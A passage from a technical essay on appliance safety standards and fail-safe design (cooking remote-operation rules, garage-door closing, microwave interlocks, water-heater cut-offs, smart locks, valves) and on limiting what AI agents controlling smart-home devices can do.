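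A separate rule for switching off remotely, which also covers other hobs, requires the appliance to confirm to the sender that it has received the command and carried it out. Without this confirmation, an agent might report that the hob is off merely because it sent the command. An earlier rule helps make the confirmation trustworthy. It doesn't allow a single fault in a switch to leave a hob element heating after someone has turned its control off, unless the element passes a test showing that it doesn't ignite cloth.

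### Confirmation at the hob

Outside the US, many countries base their rules on standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2024) is the seventh edition of IEC 60335-2-6, which covers ovens and hobs. It adds requirements for remote operation of ovens and for sensor-controlled cooking on induction hobs, including systems that a user can start or adjust remotely.

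The edition defines remote operation as commands that the user initiates out of sight of the appliance to control functions such as heating. Changing the brightness of a display or the sound of a buzzer doesn't count, whatever the distance. Changing a hob's target setting remotely doesn't count either if somebody has to confirm the change by hand at the hob.

That last exclusion amounts to a confirmation tier built into the appliance. An agent following a recipe could propose lowering the heat from 180 °C to 95 °C, but the change would take effect only when the cook pressed a button on the hob. The agent can't press that button, and the person who does is close enough to see the pan. A phone prompt also keeps the agent from confirming its own change, but it doesn't ensure that anyone is near the pan. The hob would need to display the proposed temperature so the cook knows what they are approving.

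Leaving buzzers out of the definition is more worrying, because an agent could turn down a hob's buzzer without triggering the rules on remote operation. A cook in the next room may depend on the buzzer.

The general standard behind this one, IEC 60335-1, also requires appliances that communicate over public networks to have measures against unauthorised access and transmission errors. These measures should keep strangers out, but they don't restrict an agent that the owner has connected.

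Europe had not yet adopted the new edition when national committees received the draft in November 2025. The committees had until 13 February 2026 to comment, and iTeh Standards' *Household and similar electrical appliances* lists April 2027 as the publication date. Under the draft, countries would have 36 months to withdraw conflicting national standards. Many European kitchens will therefore have appliances built to the older edition well into the 2030s.

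### Garage doors that close with nobody watching

A garage door can crush someone as it closes, and for a long time the US approach was to have a person watch it. In *Installing “Unattended Operation” GDO Devices*, Hetzel (2006) told a reader who wanted to sell automatic door-closing equipment that such devices did not comply with UL 325, the US standard for the motor units that move doors. UL and DASMA, a trade association of door manufacturers, both held this position.

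UL changed the standard three years later to allow unattended closing, according to Alarm.com's *What are the UL requirements for remote operation of residential garage doors*. The Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed adding a section on unattended operation to the federal regulation, 16 CFR 1211 (Federal Register, 2015). UL 325 gained a section on add-on controls in December 2016, according to Intertek's summary of the UL 325 revisions.

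Every residential garage door operator sold in the US must meet the federal regulation. Its main requirement, according to a 2018 notice in the Federal Register, is a built-in mechanism that can reverse a moving door within two seconds. The operator also needs a connection for an external sensor, usually an electric eye, which detects anything that breaks a beam of light across the doorway. According to UL Standards & Engagement, UL 325 requires the reversing mechanism and either an electric eye or a sensor on the door's edge. A DASMA guide (2024) lists a third option, in which the whole door acts as a force sensor.

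These protections work whether or not anyone is watching. Unattended closing has extra conditions:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Warning | A sound and a light for at least five seconds before the door starts to close |
| Type of door | A sectional door that moves vertically or a door that slides sideways, but not a one-piece overhead door or one that swings |
| Obstruction sensing | A second protection system besides the built-in reversal |
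| Enabling | At least one intentional act, such as setting a switch on the motor unit or wall control |

The warning rule comes from the federal regulation, as reproduced by LegalFix, and the door types come from DASMA (2020). In five seconds, an adult can walk about six metres, roughly the depth of a garage. Toddlers and dogs may not understand the alarm, so they depend on the obstruction sensors.

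Sensors can fail too, so the regulation requires an analysis of how the protective circuits could fail and what would follow. Lexaris's copy of the regulation also requires checks on the circuits under environmental stress. DASMA's 2024 guide mentions a backup timer that doesn't rely on the light beam and can raise the door again after 30 seconds if it hasn't fully closed. The timer is no substitute for reversal within two seconds, because someone could be trapped under the door while it runs.

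The warning that sounds before a garage door closes unattended suits AI agents well because it sounds no matter who or what sent the command, and the people in danger hear it directly, whereas a phone alert would reach only the owner. It could lose its value if an agent closed the door twenty times a day and the family stopped noticing. Some homes may not have the warning at all, since DASMA cautions that not all third-party devices and apps are certified and tells owners to check with the manufacturer.

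UL 325 requires a warning for closing, when the door can hurt somebody, while Google requires a PIN for opening. An agent needs both limits, because a platform that relied on UL 325 alone might let an agent open the garage at three in the morning. An agent can reasonably close the door unattended, provided that the door operator and any add-on are certified and the sensors work.

### Smart plugs and room heaters

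UL 858 and IEC 60335-2-6 cover cooking appliances, so they do not apply to portable heaters. The general standard, IEC 60335-1, has separate sequences of fire-resistance tests for attended and unattended appliances. Its introduction advises countries to consider specifying whether appliances without a detailed standard are attended or unattended.

A smart plug can override a manufacturer's decision about whether a heater may be operated remotely. The plug switches the power supply, so a heater whose mechanical switch was left on starts as soon as the plug turns on, without receiving a remote command itself. An agent can therefore start the heater in an empty house, even if the model was certified only for use with somebody in the room.

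When a smart plug controls a heater, both makers may have followed the rules. The plug switches safely and the heater heats safely under the expected conditions, but testing each product separately does not test the pair. The user also no longer has to enable remote operation at the heater, or does so only by leaving its switch on, which few people would think of as giving permission.

A manufacturer can forbid external control in its instructions. Whirlpool's range manual warns that the appliance isn't designed to be started by an external timer or a separate remote control system, although it also covers models with built-in remote operation. The built-in function has to meet the conditions in Supplement SA, which an external timer bypasses. But a similar warning in a heater's manual would not stop a smart plug from supplying power, and the agent is unlikely to have read the warning.

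A heater's over-temperature cut-off still works when the heater is plugged into a smart plug, but it may not respond to a curtain that has blown against the front, which somebody in the room would notice. Some heaters with electronic buttons stay off when the power returns, which would prevent a smart plug from starting them remotely, even if the designer never intended this.

The safest arrangement for a heater on a smart plug is to let an agent switch the plug off but require a person in the room to switch it on. As with locking and unlocking, Matter's access control list can't separate the two commands, so the platform would have to. It seems sensible to bar agents from switching on any plug until the owner has said what is connected to it, even though that makes lamps more trouble to set up. An owner who needs remote heating would do better with a heater that its maker designed and tested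 for remote use.

### Whether "the user" includes an agent

Both cooking standards describe remote commands as acts of "the user". Under UL 858, the user may use remote functions repeatedly once someone has enabled them. In IEC 60335-2-6, remote operation consists of commands that the user initiates. If an owner types "preheat the oven to 200 degrees" and an agent passes that on, the user has clearly initiated the command. It is less clear whether the user has initiated it if the agent sees a dinner party in the calendar and preheats the oven without being asked.

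It makes more sense to count an agent's commands as the user's. Someone could argue instead that only a person can be a user, so the standards don't permit the second command. But if no user initiated the command, it also falls outside IEC's definition of remote operation. A manufacturer could then claim that the limits on remote operation don't apply to it, which would leave the commands with the least human involvement subject to the fewest rules.

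A test laboratory can check whether a range heats up when a remote command arrives and nobody has enabled remote operation. The result does not depend on whether a person or a program composed the command, so testing would change little either way.

The broad reading has a drawback, however, because the standards rely on what users know. IEC 60335-2-6 generally doesn't take into account people, including children, who lack the experience and knowledge to use the appliance safely without supervision. An agent may have a great deal of information about cooking but none about a chopping board left on the hob. In that respect, it is more like the people the standard leaves out than a competent adult.

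IEC also warns that an appliance can comply with the standard's text but not its safety principles if it has other features that make it less safe. This warning might apply to an oven with a built-in agent. It would be harder to apply to an outside agent that the owner connects through a platform, because that agent is not a feature of the oven.

### How long one press lasts

Supplement SA specifies no expiry date for local enabling. For baking, one press of the button in March therefore allows an agent's commands in September, even if the owner didn't connect that agent until August. The person who pressed the button may have been thinking only of control from their own phone.

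The garage door regulation goes further: if an accessory needs installation and setup before it can close the door unattended, that work can count as the intentional act. The installer may then have done everything required to enable unattended closing, so someone who later buys the house might never have to enable it themselves.

UL 858 takes a similar approach to software updates. A 2025 revision requires the user's authorisation before a remote update to software with a protective function, according to Intertek's notice. But this can be a one-time event, such as registering the range or downloading the app. Ranges have until August 2028 to comply, so somebody who downloads an app in autumn 2028 may have authorised a change to the oven's protective software in 2031. This is reasonable because the manufacturer may need to repair a dangerous fault quickly, as Nest did with its smoke alarms.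 The revision also requires everything on the appliance to be switched off during the update, and the safety functions to work correctly afterwards. There is no comparable check before remote baking on what has changed in the oven since somebody enabled remote operation.

A platform could ask the owner to press a button on the range again whenever they connect an agent. That would make the permission more deliberate, but it wouldn't help if someone left a pizza box in the oven a month later. The platform could also ask the owner before each preheating whether the oven is empty, but an owner who is at work would probably be guessing.

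The door condition from before 2017 addresses the pizza box directly, because it resets the permission when the oven's contents may have changed. It also doesn't require the range to identify an agent. Owners who want to preheat remotely would have to press a button again after each use, but that seems a minor inconvenience given that an agent can start the oven in an empty house.

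## Interlocks inside the device: microwave ovens and water heaters

The door condition removed from UL 858 in 2017 only cancelled a permission. In a microwave oven, opening the door cuts the power to the part that makes the microwaves, and no permission can restore it until someone shuts the door. Storage water heaters have built-in safeguards against overheating that work similarly.

### What happens when a microwave oven's door opens

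A microwave oven cooks with a magnetron, a vacuum tube that produces microwaves when a transformer supplies it with high voltage. The US federal standard, 21 CFR 1030.10, covers ovens made after 6 October 1971. According to eCFR's *Performance Standards for Microwave and Radio Frequency Emitting Products*, it requires at least two safety interlocks, which must stop the oven from generating microwaves when somebody could reach inside. It also requires a monitor that disables the oven if an interlock fails. The wiring is up to the manufacturer, but a common design works like this:

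1. As the door starts to open, its latches release two switches.
2. Each switch breaks the circuit that feeds the transformer. Either one is enough to stop the magnetron.
3. A third switch, the monitor, closes across the transformer's supply. If the interlocks have opened, no current flows and nothing more happens.
4. If the interlock contacts that the monitor covers have stuck together, the monitor short-circuits the supply and blows a fuse. The oven then stays dead until somebody repairs it.

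The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the standard, recommended that manufacturers put one interlock on each side of the mains supply and wire the monitor in parallel with the transformer, much as in this design.

At least one interlock must be out of reach, so that neither a finger nor a straight object pushed 10 centimetres into the oven can operate it. No single component failure or adjustment in the maker's service instructions may disable all the interlocks. The standard also limits radiation leakage at 5 centimetres from the surface to 1 milliwatt per square centimetre before sale and 5 afterwards. Testers measure the leakage with the door shut and in any other position that still lets the oven run, which should detect a switch that acts too late.

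A network command can't defeat this arrangement because it can only reach the oven's controller. The controller closes a relay, but the relay and the door switches are in series, so the transformer gets power only when all of them are closed. If the door is open, the oven won't heat no matter how many times an agent sends "start". That makes the door switches stronger than a limit on PIN guesses or a time limit on silencing an alarm, both of which a program can eventually get past by repeating its attempts.

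But this protection depends on the wiring, and the federal standard doesn't mention software. If one chip read both door switches, its failure could disable both interlocks, which would break the rule on single components. That rule less clearly excludes two chips running the same faulty program, since a programming error isn't obviously a component failure. The international standard for microwave ovens is more flexible about design. The IEC (2010) edition accepts both systems with at least one concealed door interlock and alternatives to them.

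The interlocks protect people from microwaves, but not from the contents of the oven. FDA's *Microwave Ovens* warns that overheated water can explode out of a cup, and advises people not to exceed the recommended heating times. If an agent heated a mug of water for six minutes, no interlock would stop it, and the person who then opened the door could be scalded in the face. A platform could reduce this risk by requiring confirmation for long heating times.

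### Thermostat, cut-off and relief valve

An electric storage water heater has one operating control, the thermostat, and two protective controls, the cut-off and the relief valve. *Temperature Adjustment*, a bulletin from the manufacturer A. O. Smith, gives the temperatures for the thermostat and cut-off, and Watts' *Temperature and Pressure (T&P) Relief Valves* gives those for the relief valve.

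| Control | Acts at | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The chosen setting, from 32 to 66 °C (90 to 150 °F) | Switches the heating element on and off |
| High-temperature cut-off | 77 °C (170 °F) | Cuts power to the element until somebody resets it by hand |
| Relief valve | Typically 99 °C (210 °F) or 150 psi, about ten times atmospheric pressure | Lets water out of the tank |

Some of A. O. Smith's heaters have a hotter range, up to 77 °C, and their cut-off acts at 88 °C.

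Suppose an agent sets the thermostat to 55 °C and the thermostat then sticks on, so the water keeps getting hotter. At 77 °C the cut-off breaks the element's circuit, and the tank begins to cool. If the cut-off has failed too, the relief valve opens just below water's normal boiling point. Without the valve, the closed tank could hold water under pressure well above that point, and if the tank split, much of the water would turn to steam at once.

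Pressure can also rise when the thermostat is working properly. Watts gives the example of a 40-gallon tank (about 150 litres), in which the water expands by around two litres when heated. The extra water usually flows back towards the supply, but if something blocks it, the valve has to relieve the pressure. In a *CodeNotes* article for the organisation behind many US building codes, Clifton (2023) warns that a badly installed or neglected heater can be dangerous.

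An agent can't reset the cut-off or hold the relief valve shut, because neither takes commands. Manual reset is an important part of the protection. If the cut-off reset itself, a heater with a stuck thermostat could swing around 77 °C for months, with the cut-off regulating the temperature in place of the thermostat. Supplement SA forbids remote controls from causing this on a range. *Important Safety Information*, a GE water heater manual, calls for a qualified technician to reset the cut-off and for someone to find and correct the cause before the heater goes back into service.

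An agent trying to help could still undermine this protection by suggesting that an owner with cold water press the reset button. That would restore the hot water without fixing the fault. Agents that give advice about appliances should recommend calling a technician when a cut-off has tripped.

### Scalding water below the cut-off

The cut-off prevents the tank from overheating, but water can burn skin at much lower temperatures. A. O. Smith's bulletin gives approximate times for a second- or third-degree burn to normal adult skin:

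| Water temperature | Time to burn |
|---|---|
| 49 °C (120 °F) | More than 5 minutes |
| 52 °C (125 °F) | About 2 minutes |
| 54 °C (130 °F) | About 30 seconds |
| 60 °C (140 °F) | Less than 5 seconds |
| 66 °C (150 °F) | About 1.5 seconds |

The factory setting is normally 49 °C. An agent asked to cut the electricity bill might heat the tank to 66 °C overnight, when power is cheap, so the hot water lasts through the day. The tank would still be 11 °C below the cut-off, and every control would be working as designed. But somebody who turned on the shower would have about a second and a half to avoid a burn, instead of more than five minutes. According to the bulletin, the danger also varies with age and is greater for disabled people who react slowly.

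To change the setting on the heaters in the bulletin, a person has to switch off the power, remove a panel and turn a dial with a screwdriver, none of which an agent can do. A manufacturer that adds a network-connected thermostat removes this obstacle, so it should replace it with a limit on the temperature setting. A mixing valve, which blends cold water into the hot before it reaches the tap, is better still because it lets the agent store hotter water and helps if the thermostat sticks.

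Neither protective control responds to water that is too cool. Bacteria such as Legionella can grow in a lukewarm tank, so an agent that chose the lowest setting to save energy could make the water unsafe. The temperature range an agent is allowed to set therefore needs a minimum as well as a maximum.

### Control classes and what they demand of software

The cut-off in an older water heater is often a strip of two metals that bends as it warms and opens a contact. Newer appliances increasingly leave such jobs to a chip and its program, which can fail in ways that the old mechanical tests would miss, as Intertek (2026) explains. IEC's *Automatic electrical controls* (2022), the sixth edition of IEC 60730-1, covers automatic controls for household equipment, including those that use software. The standard sorts control functions into classes according to how much safety depends on them:

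| Class | Purpose of the function | Demands |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary operation, with no reliance on it for safety | No functional safety evaluation |
| B | Preventing fire, electric shock or injury | The function must tolerate any single fault, and evaluators review the software and how the maker developed it |
| C | Preventing special hazards, such as explosion | The function must also tolerate a second fault, for example through two separate channels or independent monitoring |

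*IEC/UL 60730 Functional Safety for Home Appliances*, from the chip maker Renesas, lists room thermostats and lighting controllers as examples of class A, and thermal cut-offs and laundry door locks as examples of class B.

Class B software has to check the chip it runs on. Microchip's *Class B Requirements* lists the faults the software must detect, including a stuck register (one of the chip's small storage locations), corrupted memory and a clock running at the wrong speed. A slow clock could turn ten minutes of heating into twenty. Evaluators also deliberately introduce faults to see whether the design responds as its maker predicted, and they expose it to electromagnetic interference.

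For household appliances, a 2007 IEC interpretation sheet distinguished class B from class C software by the effect of a software failure. Software must be class B if its failure would be hazardous only in combination with another fault, and class C if its failure alone would be hazardous. Microchip's *Software Classes* similarly describes class C software as preventing hazards without relying on other protective devices.

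If a program runs a water heater's thermostat and a mechanical cut-off backs it up, a bug in the program leads at worst to a tripped cut-off. If the manufacturer removes the mechanical cut-off and has the same program perform both functions, a single bug could overheat the tank, so the software would need to meet class C. Manufacturers therefore have a good commercial reason to keep the mechanical cut-off, because it is cheap and can spare them a great deal of software evaluation.

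Most of the devices an agent commands are class A, such as lamps and room thermostats. But a room thermostat can affect safety if a frail person is at home in winter. According to Intertek, IEC 60730-1 doesn't itself require a risk assessment, so the classification reflects a hazard only if the standard for that product covers it or the manufacturer has identified it.

Even class C doesn't require a check that a command is sensible. According to UL, the measures that IEC 60335-1 requires against transmission errors also cover data that matters for safety. They should therefore stop a transmission error from changing 45 °C to 65 °C, but they won't detect a fault if the agent requests 65 °C and the message arrives intact.

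### How often two safeguards fail together

Engineers often add a second safeguard in case the first one fails. How much it helps depends on whether the two fail for separate reasons. Suppose each fails once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the safeguard has to act. If their failures are independent, the chance of both failing on the same demand is:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

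Now suppose that 5 percent of each safeguard's failures have a common cause, such as a damaged cable that serves both. Those failures alone disable both safeguards this often:

5/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/20,000

The other 95 percent remain independent and coincide less than once in a million demands, so they barely change the total. A small overlap has made a double failure about 50 times as likely. These rates are only illustrative, but the pattern holds for other values:

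| Safeguards, each failing once in 1,000 demands | Share of failures with a common cause | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Two | None | Once in 1,000,000 |
| Two | 5% | About once in 20,000 |
| Two | 20% | About once in 5,000 |
| Three | None | Once in 1,000,000,000 |
| Three | 5%, affecting all three | About once in 20,000 |

With a 5 percent overlap, a third safeguard of the same kind adds almost no protection. Replacing one of the two with a safeguard that works differently would be better.

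The GE water heater's thermostat and cut-off could fail together because they form a single unit that sits against the surface of the tank. If the unit came loose, both could read too low and let the water overheat. The relief valve is a separate mechanical part, so it would probably still open. In microwave ovens, FDA was concerned about wiring mistakes and recommended that manufacturers look for wires that somebody could accidentally swap, bypassing all the interlocks at once.

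The calculations also assume that both safeguards are working when they are needed. Without the monitor, a microwave oven with one stuck interlock would seem normal, and the household might use it for years with only the other interlock for protection. The chance of radiation escaping when somebody opened the door would then be 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000,000. The monitor prevents this by disabling the oven as soon as it detects the failure. A water heater's cut-off usually has no monitor, so one that stuck ten years ago may go unnoticed until the thermostat sticks too.

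Software safeguards often overlap by far more than 5 percent. If a platform checks an agent's temperature request and also generates the owner's confirmation prompt, one bug on its server could disable both. Asking the same owner twice isn't much better, because a tired owner may make the same mistake both times. A platform's temperature limit and a mechanical cut-off have almost no causes of failure in common, so together they protect better than two checks on one server, even if each of those checks is more reliable on its own.

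### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. The United States and Canada had only 11 of the machines, according to lecture slides by Feitelson.

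The machine could treat a patient directly with a weak beam of electrons, which magnets spread over the treatment area, or produce X-rays from a far more intense beam. The software therefore had to match the beam's strength to the equipment in its path. Feitelson attributes the accidents to race conditions in how the program read the operator's input. These errors appear only when events happen in a particular order or at a particular speed, so a program can run correctly for a long time before one occurs.

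The Therac-20 had the same software error that contributed to patient deaths in Tyler, Texas, on its successor, the Therac-25. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the Therac-20's hardware interlocks limited the consequences. They also masked the error, so the machine's record made its software look safer than it was. The Therac-25 relied on its computer alone, with no hardware interlocks or supervisory circuits to catch a software mistake, according to Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015).

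Early attempts to fix the Therac-25 didn't end the overdoses. The machine in Yakima, Washington, was modified in September 1985, after an overdose in Hamilton. That December, a woman treated in Yakima developed striped reddening of the skin on her hip. Leveson and Turner report that her treatment continued and that nobody acknowledged a malfunction until after later accidents.

A maker of water heaters could repeat the mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose a bug in its electronic thermostat occasionally leaves the element on, and the mechanical cut-off has shut off the power each time. Owners report a few tripped cut-offs and no injuries. If the company concludes that its software is reliable and removes the cut-off to save money, it removes the part that prevented injuries. It should investigate each trip as a possible software failure before it considers removing the cut-off.

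Agents are more likely than people to trigger hidden timing errors. A person might change an oven's program once or twice in a minute, while an agent can start, change and cancel it within a second. Firmware that has worked for years with human users may never have received commands that quickly. Rate limits on the platform and tests with bursts of commands would help, but a hardware interlock also protects against bursts that nobody thought to test.

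An interlock described as "hardware" may still depend on software, so this needs checking too. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the case, Leveson notes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. If a cut-off opens only on a program's command, a fault in that program can keep it from opening.

Coding errors were also an unusual cause. Leveson and Turner point out that most computer-related accidents involve errors in the requirements, such as an omission or a condition in the surroundings that the designers mishandled. Requirements errors are closer to what can go wrong when an agent controls an oven. Every program might do what its developer intended, and a pizza box left in the oven would still catch fire because nobody had planned for it.

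### Unlocking the door for the wrong person

An interlock needs a physical difference between the dangerous case and the safe one, such as whether the microwave's door is open or whether the water has reached 77 °C. Manufacturers could extend this approach to some other mistakes an agent might make. For example, a water valve could close by itself after 500 litres of uninterrupted flow, no matter who opened it. Somebody filling a paddling pool might have to reopen it by hand, but that is a minor inconvenience compared with a flooded house.

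A front door lock has nothing comparable to measure. The motor draws the same current and moves the bolt the same distance whether the person at the door is the plumber or a burglar. A sensor can confirm that the bolt moved correctly, but it would do so in both cases. A camera that recognises faces would give the lock more information, but the lock would then have to classify people as allowed or not, and it could make mistakes. The camera also couldn't detect that the owner had dismissed the plumber that morning.

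Interlocks also need a safe state to fall back on, which for a microwave oven or a water heater is nearly always "off". A door lock has no equally clear safe state, because staying locked keeps out burglars but may also keep out a carer. The decision to unlock therefore has to rest on the bans, PINs and confirmations that come before the command reaches the lock, even though people can misjudge them and, as with interlocks, find ways around them.

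## What locks, valves and heating do when power or software fails

No state of a door lock is safe in every case, so its designers have to choose what it does in a power cut. A fail-safe lock needs power to stay locked, so it unlocks when the power fails. A fail-secure lock needs power to unlock, so it stays locked. Both terms normally describe only whether the door can be opened from outside, according to iDigHardware's *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022). Most locks of either type let people inside leave at any time.

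### How a locked door still lets people out

People escaping a fire may have to move through darkness and smoke, with no time to look for a key or a phone. The International Building Code, a model for US building rules, therefore requires exit doors to open from the inside without a key, special knowledge or effort, as iDigHardware's *2021 IBC Key Operated Locks* (2021) shows. The residential code has the same rule for a home's required exit door. Montana Department of Labor and Industry's *2021 IRC Means of Egress* (2024) distinguishes that door from exterior doors in general, so the rule may not cover the back door.

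A door with an electric strike can be locked from the outside and still open freely from the inside. The strike replaces the part of the door frame that the latch slots into, and it has a movable piece called a keeper. To enter, a visitor needs the strike to release the keeper so that the latch can swing through. Someone inside can leave whether or not the strike has power, because turning the lever pulls the latch back into the door.

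iDigHardware's *Fail safe vs fail secure* (2012), which its author has since updated, says fail-secure locks are more common because a fail-safe lock opens the building to everyone in a power cut. But fire safety can require either type. Under the 2024 code, electric locks on stairwell doors must unlock when the power fails, so that people can leave a smoky stairwell on another floor. An electric strike on a fire door must be fail-secure, because the latch has to hold the door shut against the fire. Magnetic locks have no latch for a lever to pull back, so manufacturers make them only in fail-safe form, and the code requires other ways to release them.

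Under US workplace rules, an exit door must not have a device that could restrict its emergency use if the device fails (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018). This is a useful test for any lock that takes commands from an agent. An ordinary smart deadbolt with an inside knob passes for most adults, because they can still turn the knob if an agent locks the door at the wrong time. However, a mechanical fault can trap them. A writer for Android Authority describes being locked inside a rental property because the smart lock's motor could no longer grip the deadbolt.

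### Home locks with a flat battery or no connection

When a battery-powered home lock goes flat, the bolt usually stays where it was, because the motor needs power to move it in either direction. Most of these locks are therefore neither fail-safe nor fail-secure. If the battery dies while the door is unlocked, an agent's later "lock" command has no effect.

Locks usually warn their owners well before the batteries run out. The Schlage and Yale models in BGR's *Owners Say These Are The Most Reliable Smart Locks* run on four AA batteries, which can last about a year, and are available with a physical key as a backup. Some locks also accept emergency power from a 9-volt battery or a USB power bank, but BGR's *This Is What You Should Do If Your Smart Lock Stops Responding* cautions that not all do. A backup key doesn't help a plumber at the door if the key is at the owner's office. An agent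 could help by repeating a low-battery warning that the owner had dismissed.

A lock with a full battery can also lose its connection. When Schlage's service failed on 30 May 2025, the rental software company Hospitable (2025) warned its customers that new access codes might not reach their locks and remote unlocking might fail. An owner who sends a visitor a temporary code should therefore check that the lock has received it. During a ten-hour outage of another lock service in April 2026, the locks still worked but the app could show the wrong status, according to Pingoru's *Smart lock incident* (2026).

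Staying locked after a failure is a poor default when it is dangerously cold outside. Hudson Valley Post's *High-Tech Malfunction In New York That Could Become Deadly* reports at least five incidents in under a week at an apartment complex where electronic fobs were the only way in. When the readers stopped recognising the fobs, tenants had to wait for staff to reset them. One tenant waited nearly an hour at about 5 a.m. in temperatures of around −15 °C.

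### Faulty updates to locks, thermostats and refrigerators

On 7 August 2017, the lock maker LockState sent its 6000i locks firmware meant for a different model, the 7000i. CE Pro's *Failed Firmware Update Takes Down 500 LockState Smart Locks* (2017) reports that the update affected more than 500 customers. About 200 of them used Airbnb, where hosts rely on such locks to let guests in. The update cut the locks off from LockState's servers, so the company couldn't send a fix. Bitdefender's *Smart locks receive bad update, hundreds taken offline* explains that customers had to return the back part of the lock or the whole lock.

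Accounts differ on which lock functions still worked. Threatpost's *Smart locks bricked by bad update* says the locks could no longer lock, while Graham Cluley's *Hundreds of ‘smart’ locks bricked by flubbed remote update* quotes a report that keypad codes stopped working but physical keys still worked. Both could be true if only the electronic functions failed. Owners couldn't have used the terms fail-safe and fail-secure to predict what would happen, because those terms describe how a lock behaves when it loses power, and these locks never did.

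Nest sent out thermostat firmware version 5.1.3 in December 2015, and a bug in it began to appear about two weeks later, as The Register (2016) reports. In January 2016 the bug drained the batteries of some thermostats, which then couldn't turn on the heating. The number of homes affected is unknown. Fine Homebuilding's *Nest glitch leaves some cold* (2016) notes the danger to older or ill people, and to empty second homes where the pipes could freeze.

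Nest published a nine-step manual reset and worked on a software fix. It said the problem was solved for 99.5 percent, which Digital Trends reports as a share of affected customers, while The Eclectic Light Company's *IoT* (2016) reports it as a share of all users. The second reading would mean that far more homes were still without heating. Because the fault appeared two weeks after the update, a manufacturer that first tried the update on a small group for one week would have found nothing wrong.

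On 22 September 2026, Samsung accidentally sent internal test software to some of its refrigerators in South Korea, and they stopped cooling. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's disastrous firmware update bricks refrigerators ahead of South Korean holiday* reports that thousands of users were affected, though Samsung has not released a figure. The Chuseok holiday was two days away, so many of the refrigerators were full, and one owner reported throwing out 20 kilograms of food.

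Some owners turned the power off and on again, but this didn't help, according to Digital Trends' *Samsung’s AI fridge update went so badly that some refrigerators stopped refrigerating*. Samsung had to send technicians to replace the firmware, free of charge. The Korean reporter 이 writes in *삼성 스마트싱스 먹통, 다른 가전으로 확산?* that, according to a company executive, Samsung had dealt with more than 97 percent of affected customers by the end of the holiday.

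The three companies sent these updates themselves, so no permission tier for agents would have stopped them. A basic function that works without the new software would have helped, such as a keyhole in the lock or a simple backup thermostat in the refrigerator.

### Safe states for valves and heating

For devices other than locks, fail-safe means going to the less harmful state. Some designs use a spring to do this when the current stops, but others stop where they are.

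| Device | Usual effect of a power cut | Less harmful state | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas valve in a heater | A spring closes it | Closed | The house may get dangerously cold |
| Wired irrigation valve | It closes | Closed | Plants may die in a long dry spell |
| Battery-powered irrigation valve | It stays where it was | Closed | As above |
| Motorised main water valve | It stays where it was, unless it has a backup battery or spring | Closed during a leak, otherwise open | Closing it may cut off fire sprinklers |
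| Heating | It stops | On at a low temperature | Off is safer if the heater itself is faulty |

The case for closing on failure is clearest for a gas valve, because escaping gas can explode, while a cold house usually gives people time to react. Reopening the valve can also be dangerous, because gas could flow unlit from a hob burner that somebody left on when the supply stopped. An agent could reasonably close the main gas valve when a detector reports a leak, but a person should check the appliances before reopening it.

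Choosing a safe default for the main water valve is harder because some homes have fire sprinklers on the same supply pipe as the taps. A valve that closes to stop a leak can leave those sprinklers dry. A leak detector that measures flow may also register a running sprinkler as a burst pipe. If a sprinkler released 50 litres a minute, a valve that closes by itself at the 500-litre limit suggested earlier would cut off its water after ten minutes, possibly while the fire was still burning.

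A plumber can avoid this by fitting the automatic valve after the point where the sprinkler pipe branches off, so that the valve controls water to the taps and appliances but not the sprinklers. An agent can't tell how the pipes run if the platform lists only "water valve". It seems sensible to bar agents from closing a main valve until the owner or installer has confirmed that no sprinklers depend on it.

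Heating needs a minimum temperature that applies even when it is switched off. Some thermostats have one for frost protection, often around 5 °C. This makes it much less dangerous for an agent to turn the heating off before the household goes away for a week in January. But 5 °C in the hallway may not protect a pipe in an unheated loft, and it is far too cold for an elderly relative who stayed at home. Frost protection also stops working if the agent cuts power to the heating system through a smart switch.

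The minimum temperature setting depends on an accurate sensor. In September 2026, the thermostat maker ecobee found a bug that made two of its models report temperatures too high. IsDown's *Bug impacting Smart Thermostat Premium and SmartThermostat With voice control* (2026), a copy of the company's notices, shows that a fix began to roll out on 9 September but had not reached some devices two weeks later. If a thermostat read 4 degrees too high, a 5 °C minimum would let the room fall to 1 °C before the heating came on. A battery failure like Nest's would remove the minimum altogether. For an empty house in a cold climate, a separate mechanical frost thermostat is a better backup than another setting in the same device.

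### A valve left open after the connection fails

Suppose an agent opens an irrigation valve at 6:00 and plans to close it at 6:20. The valve releases 15 litres a minute, so the garden should get 300 litres. At 6:05 the home's internet connection fails, and it doesn't return until 14:00. The agent's "close" command can't get through, and the valve runs for eight hours:

480 minutes × 15 litres = 7,200 litres

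A valve that stays open after a failure will leave the owner with a large water bill if it waters a flower bed, and may cause a flood if it fills a tank in the basement.

An open wired irrigation valve would stay open if the connection failed, the agent's program crashed, or the owner closed the laptop running the agent. The valve's spring doesn't help in these cases because the valve still has power.

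The agent could instead send a command that expires, as Matter allows for water valves. The valve then counts down the 20 minutes itself and needs no second message.

| What happens | "Open" | "Open for 20 minutes" |
|---|---|---|
| The connection works | 300 litres | 300 litres |
| The connection is down from 6:05 to 14:00 | 7,200 litres | 300 litres |
| The valve's reply goes missing and the agent repeats the command at 6:10 | 300 litres | 450 litres, if the repeat restarts the timer |

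In the last row, the expiring command does slightly worse. An agent could keep repeating the command, as it could with silencing a smoke alarm, so the valve also needs a limit on total time or volume. A fixed end time, such as "open until 6:20", would avoid the restart, but only if the valve's clock is right.

A platform also needs a rule for commands it can't deliver. If it stores "open for 20 minutes" during the outage and delivers it at 14:00, the valve will water the garden while guests are in it. The command therefore needs one limit on how late it may start and another on how long its effect lasts. For a valve, a start limit of a minute or two seems long enough.

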